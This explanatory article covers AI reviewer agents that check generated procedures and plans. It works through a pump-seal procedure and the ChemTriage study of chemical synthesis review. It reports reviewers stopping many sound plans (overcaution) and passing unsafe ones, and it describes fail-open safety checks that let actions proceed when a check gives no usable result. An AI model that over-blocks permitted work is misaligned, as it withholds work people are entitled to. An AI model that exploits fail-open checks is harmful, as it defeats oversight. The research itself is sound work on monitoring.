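# Using separate AI agents to check generated plans, procedures and code for errors and hazards

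## What it means for one AI agent to check another's plan

In agent-based plan review, one AI agent looks for errors and hazards in a plan, procedure or program that another has written, before anyone acts on it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now write laboratory protocols, task plans for robots, operating procedures for industrial plants and a large share of new software. People do not always have the time or specialist knowledge to read all of it closely, and review by a second agent is one attempt to make up for this.

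A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop until some condition ends the loop. The model chooses a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, and the program runs it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to make its next choice. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out that a chatbot's false statement may go no further than the screen, where a user can question it, whereas an agent's false statement can set off a wrong action or bypass a check that a policy requires.

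Two agents can run on the same underlying model. They then differ in their instructions, tools and context (the text available to the model when it produces an answer).

### The review loop

The artifact is the plan, procedure, protocol or piece of code under review. The generator is the agent that writes the artifact and usually revises it. The reviewer, which some researchers call a "judge" or "verifier", is a separate agent that inspects the artifact and reports faults.

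1. The generator writes a first version from a request and whatever reference material it has.
2. The reviewer reads that version and returns a list of faults, ideally with a place and a reason for each.
3. The generator revises the artifact in answer to the list.
4. The reviewer reads the revised version, to see whether the repairs worked and whether they brought in new faults.
5. The loop ends with an approved artifact, a rejected one or a question for a human.

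A round is one review and any revision that follows. Every review loop needs a stopping rule, because a reviewer that keeps looking for faults may keep reporting them, and the generator may then damage parts that were sound. The rule can be as simple as stopping when the reviewer reports no faults or after a set number of rounds.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) list the loop among their standard designs as Generator-Critic, where the critic reviews the artifact. They say the fault report can come from the same model under a different prompt, a different model, or a tool such as a test suite or a calculator. Such a tool is an external check, meaning that its result does not depend on a language model's judgement. Programmers use external checks wherever they can. Macedo classified fifty published loops, most of them for coding agents, and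 found that 70% relied mainly on a deterministic test or a fixed rule and only 22% on a model's judgement. A maintenance procedure is harder to test because running it requires a pump and a person standing next to it.

### A pump seal and three planted faults

Suppose that a maintenance planner asks an agent for a procedure to replace the shaft seal on a pump that moves hot water under pressure. The seal stops water from leaking out where the shaft enters the casing, and a bolted joint, the flange, holds it in place. The generator returns this (invented) procedure:

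1. Stop the pump and lock off its electrical supply.
2. Unbolt the flange and draw the seal housing off the shaft.
3. Close the suction and discharge valves to isolate the pump from the pipework.
4. Remove the worn seal, clean the faces and fit the new seal.
5. Refit the flange and tighten the bolts to 145 newton-metres.
6. Open the valves, restore the power, run the pump and look for leaks.

The manufacturer's manual gives a torque of 45 newton-metres, so step 5 contains a plain error that could stretch or snap the bolts. The procedure also has a missing hazard, a danger it should have mentioned or guarded against, because no step releases the pressure left in the line. Finally, it has an unsafe sequence. Opening the flange and closing the valves both belong in the job, but the procedure has the fitter open the flange first, while the pump is still connected to a pressurised system.

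A reviewer with access to the manual can catch a wrong torque value by comparing the two numbers. Errors of this kind are the easiest for current reviewers to find, but they still miss many of them. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A reviewer that saw only the artifact found 48% of the factual errors and 19% of the omissions. An automatic matching rule decided which errors counted as found, so both figures may be too low, but the gap between them is wide.

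The trapped pressure is harder to find because no sentence is wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difficulty in medicine, where AI tools draft clinical notes from recorded consultations and a second model checks the drafts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted fault, and recorded how often a reviewer scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight reviewer designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was an addition or alteration, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Human reviewers seem less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

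Language models probably miss omissions because they process text by relating each word to the other words present, and an omission supplies no words to relate. The test set *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports this explanation: models did substantially better when a placeholder marked where text was missing. Real plans have no such placeholders. Fox and colleagues improved detection by replacing the open question with many closed ones. Their method first lists the facts that the consultation established, then checks whether the note contains each one. The more sensitive of their two versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them, and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes.

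For the pump, the same method means listing the sources of energy that could hurt the fitter (electricity, pressure and heat) and finding the step that deals with each. Step 1 deals with electricity, but no step deals with pressure or heat. The method is harder to apply here because a procedure comes with no equivalent of the transcript from which the clinical reviewer drew up its list. The list of hazards has to come from a standard, the site's records or a model's general knowledge, and any of these may have gaps.

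Finding an unsafe sequence requires another kind of reading. A reviewer that takes the steps one at a time can pass everything in all six except the torque. To see the problem, it must track the state of the equipment. After step 1 the motor is dead, but the valves are open and the casing is full, and step 2 opens the joint in that state. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on household tasks. The best model was right 92.6% of the time when labeling a single action in a described room as safe or unsafe. When the models had to write whole plans, in rooms with about twelve potential hazards each, the best one completed 78% of the tasks safely and none of the others reached 65%. These results suggest that skill at judging steps carries over only partly to whole plans. The evidence about review is indirect, because the second test measured the writing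 of plans, and many of its hazards were things like dirty plates rather than bad ordering. Stronger models have also appeared since. Before each action, the *CAPSafe* scoring program compared the action with the current state of the room, which is what a reviewer of the pump procedure should do.

The example also shows why one round of review may not be enough. Suppose the reviewer reports the errors in the torque and the order of steps, and the generator corrects both. The fitter now correctly closes the valves first, but this traps hot water under pressure between them. The procedure still needs a step to vent and drain the casing, and a second review is more likely to catch this omission now that the valve step is in the right place.

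### Red-teaming a plan and red-teaming a model

Some designs add a red-team agent, a reviewer told to make the artifact fail or to refute a claim about it, rather than to give a balanced judgement. For the pump, it might be told that a fitter was scalded while following the procedure exactly, and asked to work out how. Such an agent should be good at finding that the flange is opened too early. It may also report far-fetched accidents, so another agent or a person has to weigh its findings.

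Red-teaming an artifact, such as a plan or a piece of code, means looking for faults in that one document, and nobody needs to trick the system that generated it. In AI policy and industry, the term usually means attacking a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In practice, people or other models send hostile prompts to a system such as GPT-4 to see whether it will produce something harmful, and the findings concern how that model behaves in general.

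Red-teaming a plan is the closer of the two to the term's older meaning. Feffer and colleagues trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, which used red teams to model Soviet behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) uses it for independent challenge to an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice began as an exercise in critical thinking and that the AI field has narrowed it to finding flaws in individual models.

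### Why use a separate agent

The simplest way to check a model's output is to have the same model review it, and researchers tried this first. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, for up to four iterations. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, including writing dialogue and making code more readable. They hardly changed in mathematics because the model rarely found errors in its own work. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote down lessons from each failed attempt before trying again, and an agent using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks in a text-based household game. But a hand-written rule or a comparison with the known answer, rather than the model's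 own judgement, often provided the signal that an attempt had failed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier self-correction experiments with and without the known answers. When the answer key was used to decide when to stop correcting, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, it fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two, as the model changed correct answers to wrong ones. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had succeeded on general tasks, but it did find good results where reliable external feedback was available.

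The verdict of 2023 no longer holds in full. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) and found that self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors in logic puzzles, where a model can check an answer against explicit constraints. It made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of those cases, but in up to 13% on broader reasoning and knowledge questions. Detecting and correcting errors also seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), three models detected between 10% and 82% of their own errors, and the one that detected only 10% corrected 29% when asked to revise.

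Handing work to a separate agent may help because models can be better at correcting errors that are presented as someone else's. The best evidence for this comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which placed identical errors either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared as the model's own. However, adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, and when Tsui used mistakes that models had made naturally, models corrected only 4% to 11% of those presented as someone else's.

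Song's experiment also suggests this, with similar reservations. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines faults found with false alarms avoided, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the artifact. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the fresh session's lead over it was within the range of chance. Song had at first claimed a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew the claim after rechecking the records.

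Clearing the context, then, seems to help only a little. The better argument for a separate reviewer is that a designer can give it what the generator lacked, such as the pump manual, a list of hazards, a simulator or one narrow question. The designer can also run it on a different model. That matters because similar models tend to make or miss the same mistakes, a problem known as correlated errors. If the generator left out the trapped pressure because its model seldom connects closed valves with stored energy, a reviewer on the same model may well miss it too, even in a fresh session.

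### False approval and unnecessary hold

A review can fail in two directions. A false approval passes an artifact that the reviewer should have stopped or questioned. An unnecessary hold stops or questions an artifact that was fit to proceed. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemTriage*, a study of review for chemical synthesis plans, define a rate for each, which in general terms are:

- false approval rate = unfit artifacts approved ÷ all unfit artifacts reviewed
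- unnecessary hold rate = fit artifacts held ÷ all fit artifacts reviewed

"Unfit" here includes an artifact that nobody can yet show to be fit. If the drawings do not show whether the pump has a vent valve, the reviewer has no grounds to approve or reject the procedure. It should escalate, which means sending the case to a human because a decisive fact is missing. Approving the procedure at that point counts as a false approval, even if the valve later turns out to exist.

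Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer that holds everything has no false approvals but is useless. Most reviewers have to act on uncertain evidence, and one that stops work on slighter doubts will catch more bad artifacts but also block more good ones. Farag and colleagues' test of single household actions shows how differently models strike this balance.

| Model | Unsafe actions passed | Safe actions stopped |
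|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro let through almost no dangerous actions but stopped more than a fifth of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 let through more dangerous actions and stopped fewer harmless ones. This trade-off does not always hold. Qwen3-32B beat GPT-4.1 on both measures, so a better reviewer can reduce both kinds of failure at once. Telling the same reviewer to be stricter generally does not reduce both. Fox and colleagues tried new wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation on their clinical reviewers, and these changed how readily the reviewers raised an alarm but did not make them usefully better at telling faulty notes from sound ones.

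The right balance between unnecessary holds and false approvals depends on how much harm each does. An unnecessary hold on the pump procedure takes up perhaps half an hour of the planner's time, while a false approval may put a fitter in hospital, so it seems reasonable to accept a good many unnecessary holds. But a reviewer that holds nearly everything can lead people to make false approvals themselves. Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many requests for confirmation begin to click approve by reflex.

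## Chemical synthesis plans: one reviewer, a committee of specialists, and a checklist

Before an automated laboratory repeats a published synthesis, someone has to check that the chemicals, vessels and controls on site match what the procedure requires. A mistake can ruin the run, damage equipment or cause a serious accident, and the reaction can't be undone. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of having language models do this check: a single reviewer, a committee of specialist agents called ChemConsensus, and a checklist-based workflow called ChemTriage. ChemTriage was the most accurate overall and the cheapest, but it still held back most of the plans that were fit to run.

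### One plan, three laboratory records

The test set has 102 cases from 34 open-access publications, three for each publication. A case is a packet of documents. It contains the goal of the experiment, the criteria for success, the fixed operating constraints, claims from the published procedure, and the laboratory's own records of its reagent batches, equipment and safety controls. Within each set of three, only one local record changes, and the plan and the rest of the packet stay the same. The right verdict depends on that record:

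- approve, if the local records support every decisive requirement
- escalate, if nothing in the records conflicts with the plan but a decisive fact is missing
- reject, if a record shows a condition that conflicts with the plan

If a packet contains both a conflict and a gap, the right verdict is to reject it, because filling the gap would not remove the conflict. This benchmark tests whether a model's verdict changes when the evidence does, unlike benchmarks of laboratory hazard knowledge, which test what a model knows in general.

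One set of cases uses a synthesis by Hirscher, Van Esselstine and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Arylation of 1,10-Phenanthroline Using an Organomagnesium Reagent*. They attached two anisyl groups, which are small ring-shaped fragments, to each molecule of phenanthroline, a compound that binds metals. The anisyl groups came from a magnesium reagent that they prepared themselves. A recipe does not fix the strength of such a reagent exactly, so they measured it by adding the solution drop by drop to 0.067 g of menthol until an indicator turned pink. This took 0.90 mL, which corresponds to 0.48 moles of active anisyl per litre, or 0.48 M. They then transferred 120.5 mL of the solution to the reaction flask:

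0.1205 L × 0.48 mol/L = 0.058 mol

Zhang and colleagues kept the 120.5 mL transfer fixed and changed the concentration in the batch record.

| Concentration in the record | Active anisyl delivered | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 M | 0.058 mol, the target | Approve |
| Not stated | Unknown | Escalate |
| 0.20 M | 0.024 mol, 41.7% of the target | Reject |

The flask holds 0.0147 mol of phenanthroline. Adding two anisyl groups to each molecule would take at least 0.029 mol of them, so the weak batch could not complete the reaction even if none of it were wasted.

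Designers in other fields have also added a third verdict. The system in *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), which handles appeals in online retail, can approve an appeal, reject it or request more information. Missing evidence rules out approval only if that evidence is critical.

Getting models to use the third verdict well is harder. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial AI systems on questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado. When prompted for a clear determination, the systems withheld judgement in an average of only 15% of cases where a decisive fact was missing. Detailed instructions to withhold judgement raised GPT 5.2's rate from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

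### The three workflows

All three workflows use GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells in three versions. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes Sol as the most powerful, Terra as mid-range and Luna as the fastest and cheapest.

The single reviewer is one call to Sol with a short prompt. Sol reads the whole packet and returns a verdict, a brief reason and, if it approves, an executable plan. It can weigh materials, equipment and procedure together, but it does not have to show which record supports each requirement.

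ChemConsensus divides the work among many agents:

1. A planner drafts a candidate plan, and a fixed program checks the plan's structure.
2. A router chooses the specialists that the case needs, from fields such as toxicology, fire safety and equipment.
3. The specialists write reports, and other agents check these for consistency and look for reasons why the plan might fail.
4. An arbiter turns the reports into a proposed verdict, with up to three rounds of revision.
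5. An integration rule, which is ordinary code and not a model, combines the proposed verdict with a summary of the findings and returns the final decision.

Sol does the planning, routing, auditing and arbitration, while Terra and Luna act as the specialists.

ChemTriage uses a requirement ledger, a table with one row for each success criterion and each fixed constraint. The reviewer may add one more row for a requirement the goal implies. Each row lists the requirement, the relevant local records and a state (established, unresolved or contradicted). In the reagent example, one row would list the amount of anisyl the reaction needs and point to the batch record, and its state would be "contradicted" at 0.20 M.

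1. Terra reads the packet and fills in the ledger.
2. If Terra marks any success criterion as unresolved or contradicted, the review ends there with an escalation or a rejection. No later stage can overturn this early stop.
3. Otherwise, Sol fills in its own ledger from the same packet without seeing Terra's. A failed success criterion again ends the review. Sol also does this if Terra fails to return a valid ledger.
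4. Where the two ledgers differ on a constraint or on the implied requirement, the program keeps the more severe state.
5. If every success criterion has passed and only Terra has objected to one of these other rows, a further call asks Sol whether the objection really blocks the run. If it does not, it becomes a note.

The program then rejects the plan if any active row is contradicted, escalates it if any is unresolved, and approves it otherwise. The models do all the chemical interpretation, and the program checks only that the ledger covers the requirements and cites valid record identifiers.

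### How often each workflow was right

| Measure | Single reviewer (Sol) | ChemConsensus | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 59.8% | 47.3% | 71.3% |
| Recall: supported plans approved | 15.6% | 51.7% | 38.2% |
| Recall: unresolved plans escalated | 84.8% | 14.3% | 84.8% |
| Recall: conflicting plans rejected | 78.8% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Cases with a verdict, of 102 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
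| Completed model calls | 98 | 1,487 | 143 |
| Estimated cost | $20.99 | $186.94 | $16.09 |
| Average time per case | 160 s | 1,203 s | 130 s |

For each verdict, recall is the share of cases that should get that verdict and did get it from the workflow. Balanced accuracy is the average of the three recalls, so a reviewer that escalated every case would score 33.3%.

ChemTriage had the best balanced accuracy, but it approved only 13 of the 34 supported plans (38.2%). It rejected none and sent the other 21 to a human. A laboratory using it would still need people to check most of its supported plans, though they would have a specific question to start from.

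The single reviewer, Sol, was even more cautious. It escalated 84.8% of the plans with a missing fact, but also 81.2% of the plans with nothing missing, so an escalation carried almost no information about whether a fact was missing. Zhang and colleagues measure this with Youden's J, here the escalation rate for incomplete plans minus the rate for complete ones. J was 3.6 percentage points for Sol, 23.1 for ChemTriage and −16.7 for ChemConsensus, which escalated complete plans more often than incomplete ones. Only ChemTriage's score was clearly above zero, but its lead over Sol, 18.8 points on the cases that both completed, could still be due to chance.

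ChemConsensus often approved or rejected incomplete plans when it should have asked for clarification. Of the 27 incomplete plans on which both it and Sol returned a verdict, it approved 12, rejected 11 and asked for clarification on four. The reagent cases show the same contrast between ChemConsensus and Sol. Sol correctly approved the 0.48 M batch and escalated the batch with no stated concentration, but it also escalated the 0.20 M batch, which it should have rejected. ChemConsensus correctly rejected the 0.20 M batch, but it escalated the 0.48 M batch and approved the one with no stated concentration. ChemTriage also approved the batch with no stated concentration. Terra had failed to return a valid ledger, so Sol reviewed the case using the ledger instructions and approved it, although it had escalated the same case under the short prompt.

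Most of the committee's 16 missing verdicts came from failures at the model provider during the committee's long chains of calls. The ranking on balanced accuracy is the same whether all the missing verdicts are counted as right or as wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared ChemTriage's false approvals and unnecessary holds with those of each alternative on the cases that both had completed.

| Comparison | False approvals | Unnecessary holds |
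|---|---|---|
| ChemTriage against Sol | 6 against 4, of 64 unfit plans | 20 against 27, of 32 fit plans |
| ChemTriage against ChemConsensus | 5 against 17, of 55 unfit plans | 17 against 14, of 29 fit plans |

ChemTriage made twelve fewer false approvals than the committee and three more holds, which seems a good exchange for almost any laboratory. The comparison with Sol is closer, since ChemTriage made two more false approvals but seven fewer unnecessary holds. If only these two kinds of error matter, ChemTriage is the better choice as long as one false approval does less harm than three and a half unnecessary holds, though a single accident could easily do more.

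The threshold depends heavily on the share of plans that are unfit. Two thirds of the test cases were unfit, which is probably far more than a working laboratory would see. If nine plans in ten were fit and the error rates stayed the same, ChemTriage would be the better choice until a false approval was about 63 times as bad as a hold. The difference of two false approvals is also small enough to be due to chance.

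### How the committee's program turned a rejection into an approval

Some of the committee's false approvals may have come from its integration rule rather than from its agents. The rule discarded any objection without a valid reference as ungrounded. An objection about missing or uncertain evidence had to cite a listed local resource already flagged "unresolved" or "conflicting", and an objection about a conflict had to cite a published claim or the status of a resource. If no objections remained, the rule approved the plan, whatever the arbiter had proposed.

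This is a fail-open rule, meaning the action goes ahead when the check produces no usable result. Zhang and colleagues traced its effect in a plan for transferring selenium from one compound to another. The published procedure called for 18, 13 and 23 mg of three reagents at 110 °C for 48 hours, but the local allocation was 12, 8 and 10 mg at 90 °C for 24 hours. The arbiter listed two blocking problems, judged that revision could not fix the plan and recommended rejection, but the program's output was "approve".

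To confirm the cause, they reran the rule on the saved reports with each of the arbiter's three possible verdicts, without calling any model. The rule returned "approve" every time, so the arbiter's verdict had no effect in this case.

They also changed the program to keep the arbiter's decisions to stop, and tried both versions on 12 development records. On the ten that both versions completed, false approvals fell from three of six to one of six, while unnecessary holds rose from one of four to three of four. Balanced accuracy rose from 47.2% to 63.9%. Ten cases are too few to estimate either rate, but the repair may have made the committee both more cautious and more accurate. A default to approval also does not explain the eleven rejections of incomplete plans in the full test.

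Requiring a reviewer to support its objections with evidence can protect correct proposals. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) applied two rules to the same reviewer output, using two small open models and 96 policy-choice tasks. Under the broad rule, the reviewer could replace any proposal. Under the evidence rule, it needed a record that a program could verify, showing that the proposal broke a binding constraint and the replacement did not. With each model, the broad rule let the reviewer replace 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The evidence rule preserved all the correct proposals and allowed just as many repairs of proposals that broke a constraint. However, it also blocked improvements to proposals that broke no constraint but were not the best available.

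The evidence rule worked in Ali's tasks because the reviewer could show that a constraint was broken by copying a number from the task data. A missing laboratory record is harder to cite, since there may be no entry for it. The committee's rule was therefore likely to discard objections about missing records, which should lead to an escalation.

Other studies also find that the rule for combining results can matter as much as the reviewers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, found the opposite failure. A rule that flagged a citation when any one database had no match raised many false alarms, and changing only the rule changed the false-alarm rate about fifteenfold. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found fail-open handling in 30 of 40 popular open-source agent systems. In one of them, Gemini CLI, an optional safety check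 allowed an action if the model's reply was empty or unreadable.

### What the ledger and the second review added

The evidence for the ledger itself comes from 30 development records from ten other publications. Sol gave the right verdict on 25 with the short prompt and 29 with the ledger. Terra with the ledger and the full ChemTriage workflow also got 29 right. With the ledger, Sol cost $5.24 and Terra cost $1.87, while the full workflow cost $3.52.

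These results probably overstate the ledger's benefit. The researchers had used the same 30 records to design ChemTriage, and switching from the short prompt simultaneously changed the instructions, the output format and how the program reached a verdict. On the main test, ChemTriage was right on 71 of 100 cases. Harder cases must explain part of the drop, because Sol's score with the short prompt also fell, to 59 of 98. Zhang and colleagues did not run Sol with the ledger on the main test, so nobody knows how much of ChemTriage's lead there comes from the ledger alone.

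Afane and colleagues provide some independent support. In their system, one agent draws up a checklist from the official guidance, a second compares each item with the facts of the case, and a third reviews both and can overturn them. The system was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the second and third agents, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%, which suggests the separate final review mattered.

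Their system decided far more of the complete cases than ChemTriage did. One likely reason is that benefit rules set out which facts count, and the researchers told their agents to accept stated facts without further proof. A synthesis has no closed list of things that could go wrong, which also limits what a ledger can catch. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by separate criteria, warns that splitting a judgement into small parts can make overall omissions harder to see. Both reviewers may miss a hazard that fits none of ChemTriage's rows.

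The second review raised the number of correct verdicts only from 70 to 71. Terra returned a valid ledger in 99 of the completed cases, and 37 of these went on to Sol. Sol corrected five wrong verdicts, made four correct ones wrong, and left 15 right and 13 wrong. The mix of errors changed more, with false approvals falling from eight to five and unnecessary holds rising by two. That may be worth paying for in a laboratory where accidents are a greater concern than delays, but the later calls made up 41% to 47% of the cost in the follow-up studies that recorded it.

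The early stop settled the other 62 cases, 51 of them correctly. It reduced costs because most cases never went to Sol. It can only escalate or reject, so it cannot produce a false approval, but it also makes Terra's mistakes final. The published counts imply that nine of the 21 unnecessary holds came from this stage.

### Shared errors and unnecessary holds

On 19 cases, both ChemTriage and the single reviewer were wrong, and on 18 of them they gave the same wrong verdict. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often among models from one developer, and every agent in this study was a version of GPT-5.6. However, the 18 matches are weaker evidence than they look, because both workflows erred mostly by holding sound plans and nearly always chose to escalate when they did so. Their wrong verdicts would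 therefore often match even if their reasons differed. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the ledger rows behind the errors to show whether the reasons were the same. A test with reviewers from several developers would show whether mixing models helps.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the unnecessary holds. A follow-up study used 64 versions of the records from eight publications in which the verdict depended on a quantity. When the models judged only the quantity, Sol was right on 60 versions and Terra on 63, and both identified every missing value. When the ledger-based workflows judged the whole plan, they approved only 14% to 19% of the versions that deserved approval.

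The hard part seems to be deciding which other facts must be settled before the run. One plan involved heating material in a sealed quartz tube, and the review included a question about how full the tube could safely be. The reference verdict was to approve the plan, but a careful chemist might well ask the same question, since pressure builds up in a sealed tube. Some of the holds counted as unnecessary may therefore result from too little detail in the test packets rather than bad reviewing.

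Other holds were plainly mistaken. In one development case, ChemTriage held a plan for lack of X-ray measurements of a product that no one had made yet. An extra call, which cost nine cents, corrected the verdict by checking whether the measurement belonged before or after the synthesis. But when the researchers added this check to the workflow and ran it on all 30 development records, it corrected one verdict and made another wrong.

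False approvals often happened because a record named the right item but omitted the decisive detail. In a plan to expose cement to carbon dioxide under pressure, the records confirmed that the laboratory had a suitable pressure vessel but did not confirm the settings for the run. ChemTriage and the committee both approved the plan. As with the clinical notes and deleted text discussed earlier, missing information was easier to notice when the records explicitly marked it as missing. With such markings, false approvals by Sol with the ledger fell from five of 24 to two, while ChemTriage's fell only from four to three.

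The test records may contain clues to the right verdict that real ones lack. A language model helped draft them, and chemists then reviewed every record and its reference verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the one record that changed in each set, and it predicted the right verdict in 92 of 102 cases. The classifier had an advantage because it was given only the record that mattered, but its accuracy shows that the wording often revealed the verdict. Rewriting 36 of the records without changing the facts did not remove the clues. A chemist on the team also re-examined the five publications behind ChemTriage's false approvals and found that records from two of them needed correcting. Leaving out those two publications did not reduce ChemTriage's lead over Sol. Records that laboratory staff wrote during ordinary work would be a better test, and the researchers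 name this as their next step.

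## Laboratory and plant procedures tested in simulation before they are run

ChemTriage and competing systems judged synthesis plans by reading documents. When robots will carry out a procedure, a program can also test the commands on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory or plant. The test fails if, for example, the simulated robot arm hits a closed lid. The error messages from this external check can guide revisions as a reviewer's comments would. However, the twin detects only the kinds of failure its builders included, so a plan that passes may still be dangerous.

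### CLAIRify: checking syntax and fixed rules

Before digital twins were used to check plans, a simpler method compared the plans with written rules. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) presented CLAIRify, a system in which GPT-3 translated chemistry instructions into XDL, a formal language for laboratory robots. A conventional program then checked that the file was well formed, that each action existed in XDL and had the required settings, and that the plan used only equipment and reagents on its list. The program returned any errors to GPT-3, which tried again, for up to ten rounds.

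CLAIRify produced a valid plan for 105 of 108 research procedures, with an average of 2.6 checks each, and for all 40 simple procedures with household chemicals. The feedback had to be specific. In a trial on ten procedures, GPT-3 produced no valid plans when the only feedback was that its last attempt was wrong, three when it received a list of errors without the faulty plan, and ten when it received both.

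Some of CLAIRify's plans were valid but used the same vessel twice without washing it, because no rule required washing. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, uses the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the general problem that a correctly written command can still be dangerous to carry out.

### PRISM's four planning agents

In *PRISM* (2026), Hsu, Setty and colleagues describe a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that narrows this gap by adding a digital twin. They tried it on two common biological procedures. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. Their version includes a dye that glows as the DNA accumulates, so a machine can read the result. Cell Painting stains cells with several fluorescent dyes and requires a long series of additions and washes in the right order.

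Four agents plan the experiment in plain English:

1. The WebSurfer agent finds the procedure online and extracts the reagents, volumes and temperatures.
2. The Protocol Planner turns this into numbered transfers of liquid between named wells, the small hollows in a laboratory plate.
3. The Critique agent, which is the reviewer, returns a numbered list of faults.
4. The Validator corrects the plan and sends it back to the Critique agent.

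The researchers wrote two sets of instructions for PCR. The constrained prompts state the volumes and well positions, and the Critique agent receives the same values. It checks that each reaction gets 20 microlitres of the main reagent mix and 5 microlitres of each other ingredient, and that DNA goes into the two test wells but not the two control wells. It also checks that there are exactly three heating and cooling steps, that every line uses a set wording, and that the robot can perform the steps in the order given. Most of these checks are like comparing the torque in the pump procedure with the value in the manual.

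The open-ended prompts give the aim, the layout of the robot's work area and a target volume, and leave the planner to work out the rest. For these prompts, a single agent does the work of both the Critique agent and the Validator. It checks whether the plan prepares enough of each reagent, avoids transfers too small to be accurate and keeps the test wells away from the control wells. The instruction on well placement rules out adjacent wells, but its example puts the tests in A1 and A3 and the controls in A2 and A4, which are next to each other. An agent that followed the example would therefore approve a layout that the rule forbids.

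### One planning agent or several

Hsu and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent that did all the planning itself. They tested five models from 2025 with both sets of prompts and allowed up to three rounds of refinement. They scored the PCR plans with the F1 measure, which penalises both missing and extra elements:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + extra + missing)

In the published results, each plan gets a pass or fail on each of six criteria under the constrained prompts and eight under the open-ended ones. A plan that fails one of six criteria scores 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

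| Model | Constrained, several agents | Constrained, one agent | Open-ended, several agents | Open-ended, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that planning with several agents was more accurate, but their scores support this only in part. With constrained prompts, the single agent did as well or better for every model. With open-ended prompts, using several agents raised the scores of GPT-5 and both Claude models but lowered those of both Gemini models. Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored slightly higher with both constrained prompts (0.88 to 0.81) and open-ended ones (0.65 to 0.63). These gaps are too small to mean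 much, since one failed criterion changes a plan's score by about 0.1 and the table appears to rest on one plan per combination.

The reference answer for PCR was one of the plans being compared. GPT-5 wrote it, working as several agents with constrained prompts, and a biologist confirmed that it was correct. That combination's score of 1.00 therefore shows only that the plan matches itself. Other correct plans may exist, and a model could lose points for writing one of them. Any resulting bias should favour GPT-5 and the use of several agents. It may exaggerate GPT-5's lead over the other models, but it cannot explain why single agents did so well with constrained prompts.

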